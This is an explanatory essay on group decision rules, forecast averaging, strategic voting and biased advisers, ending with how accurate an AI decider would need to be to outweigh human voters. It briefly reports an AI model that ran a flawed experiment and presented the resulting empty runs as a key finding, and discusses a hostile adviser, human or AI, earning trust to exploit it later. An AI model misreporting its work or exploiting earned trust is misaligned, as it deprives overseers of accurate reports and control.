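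An average of numbers can't have a larger squared error than its average member, but a majority vote on a yes-or-no question can be right less often than its average member. Suppose the cinema needs its larger room only if more than 55 people come. When the errors go in both directions, Ana and Ben say no, and the majority is right. When the errors go in one direction, Ben and Cleo outvote Ana, and the majority is wrong although a third of the group was right. The two mistaken votes can't cancel each other because there is only one wrong answer.

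A second opinion is also more useful for numerical estimates than for votes. In a vote between two people, the less reliable person's vote should never change the decision. But if two forecasters' errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, their average has a smaller expected squared error than the better forecaster's estimate, as long as the other's typical error is less than √3 (about 1.7) times as large.

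### Following the forecaster with the best record

In the second half of 2005, Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey. For the first half of 2006, Sohn's forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

Mannes and colleagues tested whether such reversals are typical. They collected 40 sets of laboratory data, in which nearly 1,400 participants made 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices. They also used about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009. For each question, they ranked the judges by accuracy on the previous question or by their record so far, and then followed the top judge or averaged the top few. The table gives each method's error as a percentage of the average judge's error. The figures for small groups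 are averages over groups of two to ten.

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 63% | 79% |
| Best judge on the previous question | 88% | 85% |
| Best judge so far | 75% | 90% |
| Small group, ranked on the previous question | 66% | 74% |
| Small group, ranked on the record so far | 58% | 76% |

In all these comparisons, the average of everyone beats a member picked beforehand overall, though not in every dataset. It beat the judge with the best record so far for all six economic indicators, but in only 27 of the 40 laboratory datasets.

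Small groups of top-ranked judges clearly beat the best judge, but their lead over the average of everyone is small and less certain. In the laboratory data, when judges were ranked on their record so far, a group needed seven members to reliably beat the average of everyone. With the economists, three were enough when the ranking used the previous forecast, and six when it used the whole record. Mannes and colleagues found these numbers by comparing several group sizes on the same data, so anyone choosing a size in advance should expect a slightly smaller gain. Their 2014 article, *The wisdom of select crowds*, extended the analysis to 90 datasets and recommended groups of five.

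In the Treasury bill surveys, always averaging the top two economists from the previous survey would have given an error of 0.51 points, the top three 0.47 and the top six 0.46, compared with 0.48 for all 11. When another 40 students could choose any number of economists, their most common choice was two, which was too few to beat the average of all 11.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A group with good records could go further and weight each forecaster by past accuracy. Economists have studied such weights since the 1960s, and forecasts that use them are often less accurate than a plain average. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises their finding that the best weighting schemes often made little or no use of past data.

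The usual explanation, which Smith and Wallis worked out in 2009, is that a group has to estimate the best weights and gets them wrong. Suppose a firm gives one forecast a weight of w and the other a weight of 1 − w. If w* is the best weight, then

expected squared error with w = expected squared error with w* + (w − w*)² × D,

where D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. Equal weights therefore cost the firm (½ − w*)² × D. If the firm estimates the weight from past data, the average cost is D times the average squared error of that estimate. Equal weights are better whenever the estimate typically misses w* by more than w* differs from one half. If w* is exactly one half, as in an example in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), estimating the weight can only do harm.

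Estimating good weights requires a long record of past forecasts. If two forecasters are about equally accurate and their errors are independent, an estimate of w* from T past forecasts has a standard error of about 1/(2√T), which is 0.1 after 25 forecasts. Estimated weights then improve on equal weights only if the best split is more unequal than about 60 to 40, meaning one forecaster's typical error is at least 22% larger than the other's. Collecting 25 quarterly forecasts takes more than six years. If the two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error doubles.

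The possible gain from optimal weights is also small. When the best weights for two forecasts are 60% and 40% and their errors are independent, equal weights raise the expected squared error by only about 4%. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, describes work by Graham Elliott showing that the gains from optimal weights are often too small to make up for the errors in estimating them. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that the economy can change, so weights that suited the past no longer suit the present.

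Records can still be useful despite this puzzle. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, cite two comparisons in which weighting people by their performance on test questions with known answers generally did better than both equal weighting and the best expert. They propose weighting each person by their "contribution", meaning how much they improve the crowd's forecast.

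They calculate a person's contribution by scoring the crowd's average forecast with and without that person and taking the difference. For a yes-or-no event, the score is 100 minus 100 times the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose Ana gave an event a probability of 80%, Ben 40% and Cleo 30%, and it happened. The average is 50%, which scores 75. Without Ana, the average would be 35%, which scores 57.75, so Ana contributed 17.25 points. If all three had said 80%, Ana's own score would still have been 96, but her contribution would have been zero. The method thus rewards people who are right when the others are wrong.

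Budescu and Chen average each person's contributions over past events, drop everyone whose average is negative, and weight the rest in proportion. They tested this on a public forecasting website where 1,233 volunteers had predicted 104 current events in business, politics and other fields. Only 420 had answered ten or more questions, so most had records too short to use. The contribution weights gave more accurate forecasts than either equal weights or weights based on each person's own accuracy. Budescu and Chen found the same in economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank over 53 quarters, and Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament.

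Part of the gain probably comes from dropping people who make the crowd less accurate, as with the small groups of Mannes and colleagues. An open website attracts more such people than a panel of professional economists, so the case for using track records is stronger for the website.

### Doctors reading scans

Medical diagnosis is closer to the voting model, since a scan either shows cancer or doesn't. In 2016, Ralf Kurvers, Max Wolf and their co-authors analysed more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. They formed groups and took either the majority's diagnosis or the most confident doctor's. As the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* explains, the groups beat their best doctor only if the doctors were about equally accurate. If their accuracy differed too much, following the best doctor was better, whatever the size of the group.

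*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* measures how much is "too much". Thirteen chiropractors and radiologists each read 300 X-rays of the lower spine, and the researchers examined every possible group of three. They picked the best reader on separate images, so the comparison is with a member chosen beforehand.

Accuracy here is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where sensitivity is the share of abnormal images a reader recognises and specificity is the share of normal ones. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The majority was more accurate than the best reader when the average gap in accuracy between two members was below 0.17, and less accurate when the gap was larger. In a second dataset, with 14 people reading magnetic resonance images, the majority's advantage also shrank as the gap grew.

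This figure of 0.17 agrees well with the theory. In the group where Ben and Cleo are each right 70% of the time, the expert rule overtakes simple majority when Ana is right about 84.5% of the time. If each of them is equally good at recognising either answer, the average gap between them is 0.19 on the same scale. But the readers' errors may not have been independent, and the 286 possible groups all came from the same 13 people, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere.

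Hospitals often choose an expert by specialty instead of by record. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) compared groups of doctors with individual doctors on cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors work through written cases. Groups of nonspecialists were more accurate than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field. Even groups of two doctors were more accurate than individuals, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. A specialist's title is therefore weak grounds for ignoring other doctors, at least on written cases. An individual specialist with an excellent record might still have beaten the groups.

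Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) found in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* that a pool of radiologists reading mammograms can outperform even the best of them. Besides simple majority, they tested quorum rules, under which a patient is recalled for further tests once a set number of radiologists recommend it.

When no one has recorded how often doctors are right, their agreement with colleagues can help identify the good ones. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, measured how often each person agreed with the others and how often that person was right. The rank correlation between the two was 0.83 for 40 dermatologists, 0.84 for 90 geopolitical forecasters and 0.84 for 99 people judging which of two cities is larger, but only 0.56 for 101 radiologists reading mammograms. People chosen for their agreement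 on some cases also did better than average on other cases.

Agreement with others is a guide to accuracy because the good judges in these datasets tended to give the same answers, while the poor ones made different mistakes. On cases that most people got wrong, those who agreed with the others were not more accurate. A hospital that selected doctors by how much they agreed with their colleagues could lose the doctor who notices what everyone else misses, while Budescu and Chen's method would reward that doctor.

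### Pairs who share their confidence

Two people may do better together than the more reliable of them does alone if each can say how sure they are. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested this with pairs of people who watched two brief displays and said which one contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each person answered alone, and if they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer.

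In the first experiment, 15 pairs of partners with similar ability gave joint answers that were more accurate than the better partner's. In another experiment, 14 pairs could see each other's choices and learned the correct answer each time, but they couldn't talk. They did no better than their better partner, as the theory of two-person votes implies. Another 11 pairs could talk but never learned the correct answers, and they still beat their better partner. Talking therefore helped pairs more than knowing each other's record did.

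The researchers explain this with a model in which each person reports the strength of what they saw, divided by the typical size of their own errors. The pair then goes with whoever is more confident. If s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities, meaning how reliably they detect small differences, the pair's sensitivity is

(s₁ + s₂)/√2.

The √2 is there because adding two reports also adds their random errors. Two equally good partners together are about 1.4 times as sensitive as one, so if each is right 70% of the time on a given display, the pair is right about 77% of the time. But a pair outperforms its better member only if the weaker partner is more than about 41% (√2 − 1) as sensitive as the stronger one. If one partner is right 70% of the time and the other 55%, the pair is right only 68% of the time.

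To test this, Bahrami and colleagues secretly made the displays harder to see for one partner on some trials. The pairs then had no reliable advantage over their better partner, and most pairs below the 41% limit did worse than the better partner alone. If a pair had perfect information about both people's observations and reliability, its sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never below that of the better partner. Pairs do worse than this because confidence alone does not give the more reliable person enough influence.

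The model also assumes that people who are more confident are more likely to be right. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, published in January 2026, describes experiments by Asher Koriat in which confidence was misleading, but pairs still relied on it and did worse than individuals. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) found in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* that general practitioners' confidence tracked their accuracy in only one of two datasets. A medical team should therefore check whether its members' confidence predicts their accuracy before letting the most confident doctor decide.

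### Best member, small group or everyone

Following the best member makes sense when one person is much better than the rest and the group can tell who it is. Mannes and colleagues give the example of a cardiac arrest in a restaurant, where the other diners should look for a doctor rather than vote. In the spine X-ray experiment, researchers could identify the best reader because they had 210 images with known diagnoses. Few committees have such a record, and in economic forecasting the top forecaster was not a better guide than the average, even with decades of data.

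A small select group is the better choice when many people are available and their records are informative but short. Whoever picks the group then has to find only several of the better people, not the single best one. In Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Jack Soll recommends the method when there are perhaps 30, 40 or 100 people to ask.

Forecasting contests also support selecting skilled members. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared prediction markets, where people trade on future events, with polls, where they state probabilities. The difference between elite forecasters and the rest was substantially larger than the difference between markets and polls, so who made the forecasts mattered more than how the organisers combined them. McAfee and Suri studied fantasy soccer, where millions of people pick teams of Premier League players, and found that small groups of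 skilled players, chosen in advance, beat the larger crowd.

When nobody knows who is better, or everyone is about equally good, the group should average everyone's numerical estimates. Adding people who are no worse on average doesn't raise the expected squared error of the group's average. But on yes-or-no questions, a large crowd can do worse than a small one. *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016) reports work by Mirta Galesic and colleagues in which groups of about five to seven were likely to outperform larger ones on such questions.

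This can happen when a group faces both easy and misleading questions. Suppose half of a hospital's cases are easy and half are misleading, and each doctor is right on 80% of the easy cases and 40% of the misleading ones. A single doctor is then right 60% of the time overall. If the doctors' errors are independent within each type of case, a majority of five is right 63.0% of the time and a majority of seven 62.8%. A majority of 101 is right about 51% of the time, because it gets nearly every easy case right and nearly every misleading case wrong.

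## When voters or experts have aims of their own

The comparisons so far assume that members want the correct answer and vote for the option they believe is correct, but either assumption can be wrong. People who share a goal can have good reasons to vote against their own judgment, and people with other goals can do so for worse reasons.

### Voting against your own judgment

Suppose the same five doctors, who each detect a disease in 70% of patients who have it and rule it out in 90% of those who don't, decide by simple majority. One doctor finds no sign of the disease. That finding alone lowers the chance of disease from 50% to 25%, so a no vote seems obvious.

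But this doctor's vote changes the diagnosis only if the other four split two to two. If they vote according to their findings, that split gives odds of 49 to 9 in favour of disease, because a yes is stronger evidence than a no. The doctor's own negative finding lowers the odds to 49 to 27, which still favours disease. A doctor who wants the group to be right should therefore vote yes.

Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that sincere voting can fail in this way even when everyone wants the same outcome. It need not be a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. In this example, the voting threshold causes the problem. If two yes votes were enough for a diagnosis, each doctor would do best to vote according to their own finding. Sincere voting is rational in Condorcet's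 case, where members are equally competent, the answers are equally likely and the mistakes are equally bad, because simple majority is already the best threshold there.

If all five doctors reasoned their way to voting yes, their votes would carry no information. They do better if one of them always votes yes and the other four vote sincerely. The group is then right 93.2% of the time, compared with 91.4% if all five are sincere, and no single doctor can improve on this by voting differently. In 1998, Andrew McLennan gave a general argument for why such solutions exist. When voters share a goal, anything that helps one of them helps them all. A set of strategies that makes the group as accurate as possible is therefore an equilibrium, because no single voter can gain by departing from it.

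McLennan's argument doesn't give a group a way to find the best equilibrium, and there can be bad ones too. If all five doctors always vote yes, no single doctor can change the diagnosis, so none has a reason to vote differently.

### Unanimous juries

When conviction requires a unanimous vote, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. Their agreement would be strong evidence of guilt, so a juror who privately believes the defendant innocent may vote to convict.

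Suppose twelve jurors must be unanimous to convict, and each juror's evidence points to the right verdict 70% of the time. Guilt and innocence are equally likely, and the jurors consider the two possible mistakes equally bad. In the equilibrium where all of them use the same strategy, a juror whose evidence points to innocence still votes to convict 82% of the time. The jury then convicts 20.7% of innocent defendants and acquits 47.8% of guilty ones. If seven votes were enough to convict, it would be an equilibrium for each juror to vote as their own evidence suggests, and the jury would convict 3.9% of innocent defendants and acquit 11.8% of guilty ones.

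Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that a unanimity rule can make juries likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty, and that a larger jury can convict innocent people more often. In the example, a jury of three would convict only 14.1% of innocent defendants. But the danger to innocent defendants depends heavily on the jurors' standard of proof. If the twelve jurors required odds of guilt above 9 to 1 before convicting, they would convict 0.5% of innocent defendants but let 86% of guilty ones go free.

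Real jurors also talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) changes the model to allow communication or mistrials and finds general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium. Under those conditions, unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other voting rule. The case against unanimity is therefore stronger for a committee that votes without discussion than for a jury that deliberates.

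### Leaving the vote to better judges

Members who know little can sometimes help most by abstaining. Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time and Cleo 60%, and they toss a coin when they disagree. Cleo's vote matters only when they disagree, and in those cases Ana is six times as likely to be right. By voting, Cleo lowers the pair's accuracy from 90% to 75%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer named this problem the swing voter's curse in 1996.

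Their model divided voters into those who knew the answer and those who knew nothing. McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, studied elections in which everyone knows something but competence varies. Citizens below a certain level of competence abstain and leave the decision to those who know more. In a very large electorate, the log-odds of being right at this cut-off are half the log-odds at the average competence of those who vote. If competences are spread evenly between one half and 1, citizens vote only if they are right more than 70.7% of the time, and turnout is 59%.

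Average competence in this electorate is 75%, so some people who vote are worse judges than the average citizen. Their votes still improve the decision, and McMurray proves that the equilibrium turnout is the best possible. The outcome resembles a restricted majority rule, but nobody has to rank the members. Citizens only need to know how their competence compares with everyone else's, though they can get this wrong because confidence doesn't always match accuracy.

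### Advisers with a different goal

Suppose a minister must choose a budget between £0 and £100 million, and the best amount is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. An adviser knows the best amount but wants to spend £10 million more. If the minister believed whatever figure the adviser gave, the adviser would add £10 million, so the minister can't take exact figures at face value.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that vague advice can remain credible. In this example, the adviser can credibly report only whether the best amount is above or below £30 million, and the minister then spends £65 million or £15 million. At exactly £30 million, the adviser would like to spend £40 million, which is halfway between the two, and so has no reason to prefer either message. The number of distinct messages an adviser can credibly send is the largest N for which

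2N(N − 1)b < 1,

where b is the adviser's bias as a share of the whole range. With a bias of £5 million, three messages are possible. From £25 million upwards there is only one, so the advice tells the minister nothing.

The minister may do better to let the adviser decide. The budget would then always be £10 million too high, whereas the typical (root-mean-square) error with two-message advice is £17.6 million. Wouter Dessein argued in 2002 that delegation is better than asking for advice when the conflict of interest is small compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. In this example, delegation is better until the bias reaches about £29 million. This counts in favour of the expert rule, because a mildly biased expert who decides can use all of their knowledge. But it depends on the expert wanting nearly the same thing as the group. In a yes-or-no decision, an expert who wants a yes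 whatever the facts will choose yes every time.

In 2001, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied a version of this model in which two informed experts speak in turn. They showed that consulting a second expert always helps if the two have opposite biases, but never helps if both want to spend too much.

Advice that goes against an adviser's known interest deserves more weight. Suppose an adviser knows which of two options, a or b, is correct but earns a commission on a. The adviser always recommends a when it is correct, and also recommends it 40% of the time when b is correct. If the adviser recommends a, the odds that a is correct rise by a factor of only 2.5, whereas recommending b proves that b is correct.

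An adviser can also manipulate a group without lying, by choosing which evidence to gather. Suppose 30% of proposed reforms are good, and a committee approves a reform only if it is more likely good than bad. An adviser who wants every reform approved commissions a study of each one, designed to come out positive for all good reforms and just under 43% of bad ones. After a positive result, the reform is slightly more likely to be good than bad. The committee therefore approves almost 60% of reforms, about half of them bad, and is right about 70% of the time, as often as if it had rejected every reform.

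The adviser has more ways to influence the vote when voters differ. Alonso and Câmara (2015), in *Persuading Voters*, analyse a politician who designs the evidence so that different results persuade different coalitions. Under simple majority, this can leave most voters worse off than if the politician had no influence.

### Following an expert too closely

People can give an expert too much influence even if the expert is honest. In *Expert information and majority decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017), committees of seven or fifteen voted on which of two boxes contained a prize. Each member received a private hint that was right 65% of the time. In some committees, everyone also saw the same "expert" hint, which was right 70% of the time.

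The expert hint was only slightly better than each private one, so members should have given it little weight. In the best equilibrium where everyone uses the same strategy, members of a fifteen-person committee follow their own hint 97.5% of the time when it contradicts the expert's. In the experiment, they did so only 31% of the time, and that rate hardly changed over 60 rounds.

| | Seven members | Fifteen members |
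|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the expert hint | 97.8% | 100% |
| Accuracy with the expert hint | 73.9% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy without it | 70.0% | 82.8% |

The fifteen-person committees would have been right 88.3% of the time if everyone had voted for their own hint. The seven-person committees with and without the expert hint did not differ statistically significantly in accuracy, partly because members of the committees without it often voted against their own hints.

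Many participants didn't realise how accurate a majority can be. At the end of some sessions, they chose whether a computer should follow all fifteen private hints or only the public one. They answered once for a public hint that was right 70% of the time and once for one that was right 60%. The private hints were the better choice both times, but only a third of the participants who had seen the expert hint got both answers right. Even those participants followed their own hint only 46% of the time when it disagreed with the expert's, compared with 21% for the rest. Most of them probably saw little point in going against the expert, since the committee always followed the expert.

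Kawamura and Vlaseros chose accuracies so that deferring to the expert would make a committee less accurate. If the expert had been right more than 99.3% of the time, a fifteen-person committee would have been correct to follow the expert every time. But the experiment shows that a formal majority vote can work like the expert rule in practice. When it does, the vote offers no protection against an expert with other goals.

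*Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros 2015), an earlier version of the paper, proposes solving this problem by telling only some members what the expert thinks. The right number to tell is the expert's log-odds weight divided by an ordinary member's, rounded down. Here the ratio is 0.85/0.62, or about 1.4, so one member should follow the expert and the others should follow their own hints. A fifteen-person committee would then be right 89.2% of the time.

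An expert can also gain too much influence by having a larger audience than the others. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks*, Buechel and Mechtenberg (2016) formed groups of five experts, each right 60% of the time, and four people with no information of their own. If the four abstain and the experts vote sincerely, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. But if all four follow the same expert, that expert controls five of the nine votes, and the group is right only 60% of the time.

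Participants partly understood this. They followed recommendations 80% of the time when four of the experts had one listener each, but only 52% of the time when one expert had all four listeners. In 68.6% of rounds with the single dominant expert, the group's decision matched what most experts had seen. The figure was 74.3% when nobody could communicate, though the evidence for this difference was weak.

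The effect was clearer in a second study, which had three experts who were each right 80% of the time and four computer-controlled partisans who always recommended and voted for the same option. Listeners couldn't tell whether their adviser was an expert or a partisan. When all four listeners had the same adviser, they were wary but still followed the recommendation too often, 46% of the time. The group's decision then matched the experts' majority in 68.5% of rounds, compared with 77.0% without communication.

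An expert's large audience isn't always a problem. Buechel and Mechtenberg note that giving one expert five votes and each of the others one would be ideal if the first were right 90% of the time and the others 60%.

### Advisers who want more influence

Some experts don't care what the group decides but want it to trust them. In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017), Tim Roughgarden and Okke Schrijvers asked whether such experts would still report what they believe under learning methods that, like multiplicative weights, reduce an expert's influence after bad advice.

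Whether experts benefit from reporting honestly depends on how the group measures mistakes. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Announcing 100% lowers it to 0.3, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating. If the penalty is the square of that distance, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest forecast and 0.3 for announcing 100%, so honesty is best. Roughgarden and Schrijvers designed methods that keep experts honest when the group's own loss depends on the plain distance, but they proved that no method can match the best regret guarantees available with honest experts in that case.

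Yes-or-no advice can be dishonest too. Suppose ten advisers have equal weight, and the group halves the weight of anyone who is wrong. Nine recommend option a. The tenth thinks b has only a 40% chance of being correct. The tenth would keep 10% of the total weight by joining the others, whichever option is correct. Recommending b would raise this share to 18.2% if b is correct and lower it to 5.3% if not, for an average of 10.4%. The tenth adviser can therefore expect to gain influence by recommending the option they think is probably wrong.

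Rupert Freeman, David Pennock and colleagues developed a rule in 2020 that removes this incentive. It raises or lowers each adviser's share in proportion to the difference between the group's average loss and the adviser's own. In the example, the tenth adviser would gain as much from being right about b as they would lose from being wrong, so recommending b would benefit them only if it were more than 50% likely to be correct. The rule also keeps regret low. But it guarantees honesty only from advisers who care about their influence in the next round and don't plan further ahead.

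A good track record doesn't show what an adviser will do when they have more to gain from giving a wrong answer, so an adviser can earn trust with good advice and exploit it later. In the panel with one expert at 80% and four members at 60%, halving a member's weight after each mistake gives the expert about a million times as much weight as anyone else after 100 rounds. The expert could then give bad advice 18 times in a row and prevail each time, even if all four other members were right. The learning method eventually corrects the expert's weight, but the expert may have wanted only one disastrous decision.

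### How each rule fails

To compare the rules at their worst, suppose a hostile member knows the correct answer and always votes against it. The table shows what happens on Grofman's panel of two strong members (right 90% of the time) and three weak ones (right 60% of the time) if one member becomes hostile and the panel doesn't notice. When the hostile member is strong, it is the one the panel follows under the expert rule.

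| Rule | Nobody hostile | One strong member hostile | One weak member hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rule | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Log-odds weights | 92.7% | 58.3% | 87.5% |
| Simple majority | 87.7% | 60.5% | 74.5% |

Under the expert rule, hostile members can do no harm unless one of them is the expert, who controls every decision. On this panel, the expert rule loses its lead over simple majority if the chance that the expert is hostile exceeds 3.7%. Weighted voting stays ahead of simple majority until that chance reaches about 70%. But if both strong members are hostile, the weighted vote is always wrong, while simple majority is still right 21.6% of the time.

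Under simple majority, a hostile minority matters only when the other members are closely divided, which happens often in small groups. Nine honest members who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 90.1% of the time. This falls to 80.6% if one of them becomes hostile, 64.7% if two do, and 42.0% if three do.

In a very large group with independent honest members of competence p, the majority is almost certain to be right as long as the hostile share of the group is below

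1 − 1/(2p).

The limit is 44% if honest members are right 90% of the time and 29% if they are right 70% of the time. It falls to 2% if they are right only 51% of the time, because such voters are always closely divided. Simple majority therefore protects a competent group well, but an electorate only slightly better than chance is easy to subvert.

Groups that combine numerical estimates can protect themselves against hostile members by using the median instead of the average. A single hostile member can shift the average as far as they like, but the median stays within the range of the honest estimates as long as fewer than half the members are hostile.

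A group that suspects an adviser of being hostile can also give that adviser less weight. If an adviser is right with probability p when honest and is hostile with probability h, their recommendation is correct with probability p(1 − h). For an adviser who is right 99% of the time when honest, a 5% chance of hostility lowers the probability of a correct recommendation to 94% and the log-odds weight from 4.60 to 2.76.

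However competent the adviser, human or AI, the weight can never exceed

ln((1 − h)/h),

which is 2.94 when h is 5%. Four independent colleagues who are each right 70% of the time have a combined weight of 3.39. If all four disagree with this adviser, the group should side with them, even if the adviser never makes an honest mistake. Greater competence can't change that, but halving the chance of hostility would raise the limit to 3.66, and a perfectly competent adviser would then outweigh all four.

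## How accurate a single AI decider would have to be

Suppose a city council could let one AI settle its decisions. The AI shares the council's aims and is right 99% of the time, so its odds of being right are 99 to 1. Each councillor is right 60% of the time, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1, and the AI errs independently of the councillors. If eleven councillors all disagree with the AI, their combined odds are 1.5¹¹, or about 86 to 1, so the council should follow the AI. If twelve disagree, their combined odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, so the council should side with them.

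An AI that is right 99.9% of the time has odds of 999 to 1. That outweighs seventeen unanimous opponents who are each right 60% of the time (1.5¹⁷ is about 985), but not eighteen (1.5¹⁸ is about 1,478). This AI makes a tenth as many mistakes as one that is right 99% of the time, but it can outweigh only six more opponents, because each extra opponent multiplies the odds against it by 1.5.

The council could also compare the AI with a referendum. Suppose n voters judge independently and are each right 51% of the time. The share of voters who are right averages 0.51, with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. The majority is wrong when that share falls below 0.5, which is 0.01, or about 0.02√n standard deviations, below the average. For this to happen in only one referendum in a thousand, 0.02√n must be about 3.09, so n must be about 23,900.

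| AI is right | Unanimous opponents needed, each right 60% | Unanimous opponents needed, each right 70% | Independent voters at 51% whose majority is as accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 3 | 4,100 |
| 99% | 12 | 6 | 13,500 |
| 99.9% | 18 | 9 | 23,900 |
| 99.99% | 23 | 11 | 34,600 |

On these assumptions, a small town could match an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. But the result changes if voters have even a very slight tendency to make the same mistakes. Suppose the share of voters who are right varies from question to question around 51%, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The correlation φ between two voters' errors is then 0.05²/(0.51 × 0.49), or about 0.01, which limits the electorate to 100 effective votes. However many people vote, the majority is right on only about 58% of questions, those where the share is above one half. Even a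 60–40 result multiplies the odds that the winning option is right by only about 2.2. An AI that is right 99% of the time should therefore win nearly every disagreement with such an electorate.

### A heavy weight comes before sole rule

Independent voters deserve much more influence. If 24,000 of them are each right 51% of the time, their majority is wrong about once in a thousand decisions, as is an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. The AI's log-odds weight is 6.91 and each voter's is 0.04, so a lead of 173 votes outweighs the AI. The correct option's expected lead is 480 votes, so the council should follow the voters if the AI disagrees with a typical result. A weighted vote that includes both the voters and the AI is wrong about four times in 100,000.

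If a hundred independent people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they can overrule an AI that is right 99% of the time whenever they oppose it by at least twelve votes, the combined decision is right 99.7% of the time. They would still roughly halve the errors of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time.

With only twelve people, the gain is negligible. If the AI is right 99% of the time, all twelve oppose it in about one decision in 26,000. Siding with them in those cases prevents about five mistakes per million decisions, and a council could reasonably decide that this isn't worth twelve people's time.

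If a group knows how competent its members are and how their errors are related, adding votes at their proper weight never lowers accuracy, because the group can always keep making the decisions it would have made without them. The AI should decide alone, with no combination of other votes able to overrule it, only if its odds of being right exceed everyone else's multiplied together. For a hundred independent people who are each right 60% of the time, that product is 1.5¹⁰⁰, so the AI could make only about one mistake in 400 quadrillion decisions. At much lower levels of accuracy, the theorems support giving the AI a very heavy weight but not ignoring everyone else.

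### Whether the AI is really right 99% of the time

To be 95% confident that an AI is right at least 99% of the time, a council would need to see 299 correct answers in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. For 99.9%, it would need 2,995. The questions must also resemble the ones the council will ask later.

A model with a high average score can still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they tried each variant four times, they got all 16 answers right in only 85.8% of the groups on average.

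If errors were independent from one try to the next, a model at 97% would get all sixteen answers right only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. (The scores probably understate accuracy on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions on which some model had failed.)

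The weight an AI should have depends on whether its errors cluster on certain questions. Suppose an AI is right 99.9% of the time on 98% of a council's questions and 55% of the time on the rest, for an average of 99%. On the difficult questions, its log-odds weight is only 0.20, half that of a single councillor who is right 60% of the time. The council should ask people about those questions if it can recognise them. Otherwise, it will give the AI a weight of 4.60 on every question, based on its average accuracy.

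People may be good at catching such errors because they and the models find different things hard. Kelly and colleagues compared human and model accuracy across 19 types of question and found a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had some of their lowest accuracy on counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

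Which AI is the best judge also depends on the kind of question. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on the general capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI, but Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering.

A high rank on benchmarks doesn't guarantee good work either. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's jobs, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard it expects of employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index, yet GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower on the work tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that models in an earlier round did better on clearly defined tasks than on those requiring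 judgment. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran an experiment that left other models so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing, and then treated these failures as a key finding about the models.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 close to the level of most human experts on most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. Mollick adds that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder to test for.

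Many public decisions cannot be tested. A council that rejects a bypass never learns how traffic would have flowed with it. Other questions, such as whether a policy is fair, may have no correct answer. The 99% figure can come only from questions that somebody can score, so applying it to the others is a guess.

### People and AI deciding together

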